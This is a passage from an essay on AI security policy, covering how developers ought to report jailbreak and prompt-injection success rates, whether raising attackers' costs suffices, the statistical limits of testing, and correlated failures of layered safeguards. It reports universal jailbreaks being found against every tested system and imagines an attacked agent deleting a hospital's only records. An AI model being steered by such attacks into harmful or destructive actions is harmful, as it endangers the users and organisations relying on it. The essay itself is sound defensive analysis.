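The developer should report the rate at which attacks still succeed, even when it is embarrassing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* relays a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker who combined known techniques, and describes it as still a meaningful risk. If no attack succeeds in a test, the developer should report an upper limit on the rate instead of zero.

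How much harm a failure causes usually depends on the customer as well as the developer. An agent with an 8.5% failure rate can do little harm if it can only access one public calendar, but most companies would find the same agent unacceptable if it could access their bank account. The developer can describe what a successful attack made the model do, while the customer knows which accounts and files the model will be able to reach.

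### Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

OpenAI's aim for Atlas is to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. People handle many other kinds of crime this way. Banks, for example, accept some fraud, try to keep it unprofitable and compensate the victims. If a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds of up to £50 and 0.1% of 10,000 attacks succeed, the shop can expect to lose ten refunds, worth at most £500. The shop does not need a proof that every attack will fail, and halving the success rate would save it up to £250.

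There is good evidence that developers can make their systems harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had examined. But finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes of expert time on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That would discourage many casual attackers, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

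Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works. If a single success could contribute to mass casualties, average loss is no longer a sensible measure, because nobody can reverse the damage or compensate the victims.

Testing alone cannot establish the low attack success rates that such cases require. If an operator expects a million independent attempts and wants the chance of even one success to be below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials without a success, more than 50 times the number of messages in Gray Swan's November contest. The trials would also have to resemble the attacks that real attackers will use, which nobody can ensure.

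Supporters of the cost-based view can reply that one dangerous answer does not give an attacker a weapon. The attacker may also need many other correct answers, materials and practical skill, and the provider may detect the attempts through monitoring and close the account. This is a strong argument for measuring the difficulty of completing the whole harmful project, and it explains why Anthropic tests for universal jailbreaks. The argument is weaker when a single action does the damage, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a hospital's records.

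Several layers of defence can greatly reduce risk, but developers can multiply the layers' failure rates only if the failures are independent. If so, a model that fails on 1% of attacks and a filter that misses 1% would both fail on only 0.01%. But the same disguised request may fool both. In the screen-use test of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a much smaller improvement than people might expect from a second layer.

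Making attacks harder therefore seems sufficient when the operator can limit the damage from each successful attack and recover from it. When one success could be catastrophic, a low measured success rate is not enough, and the operator also has to limit what the system can do or who can use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.1, whose general-use version has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain biology and cyber-security tasks.
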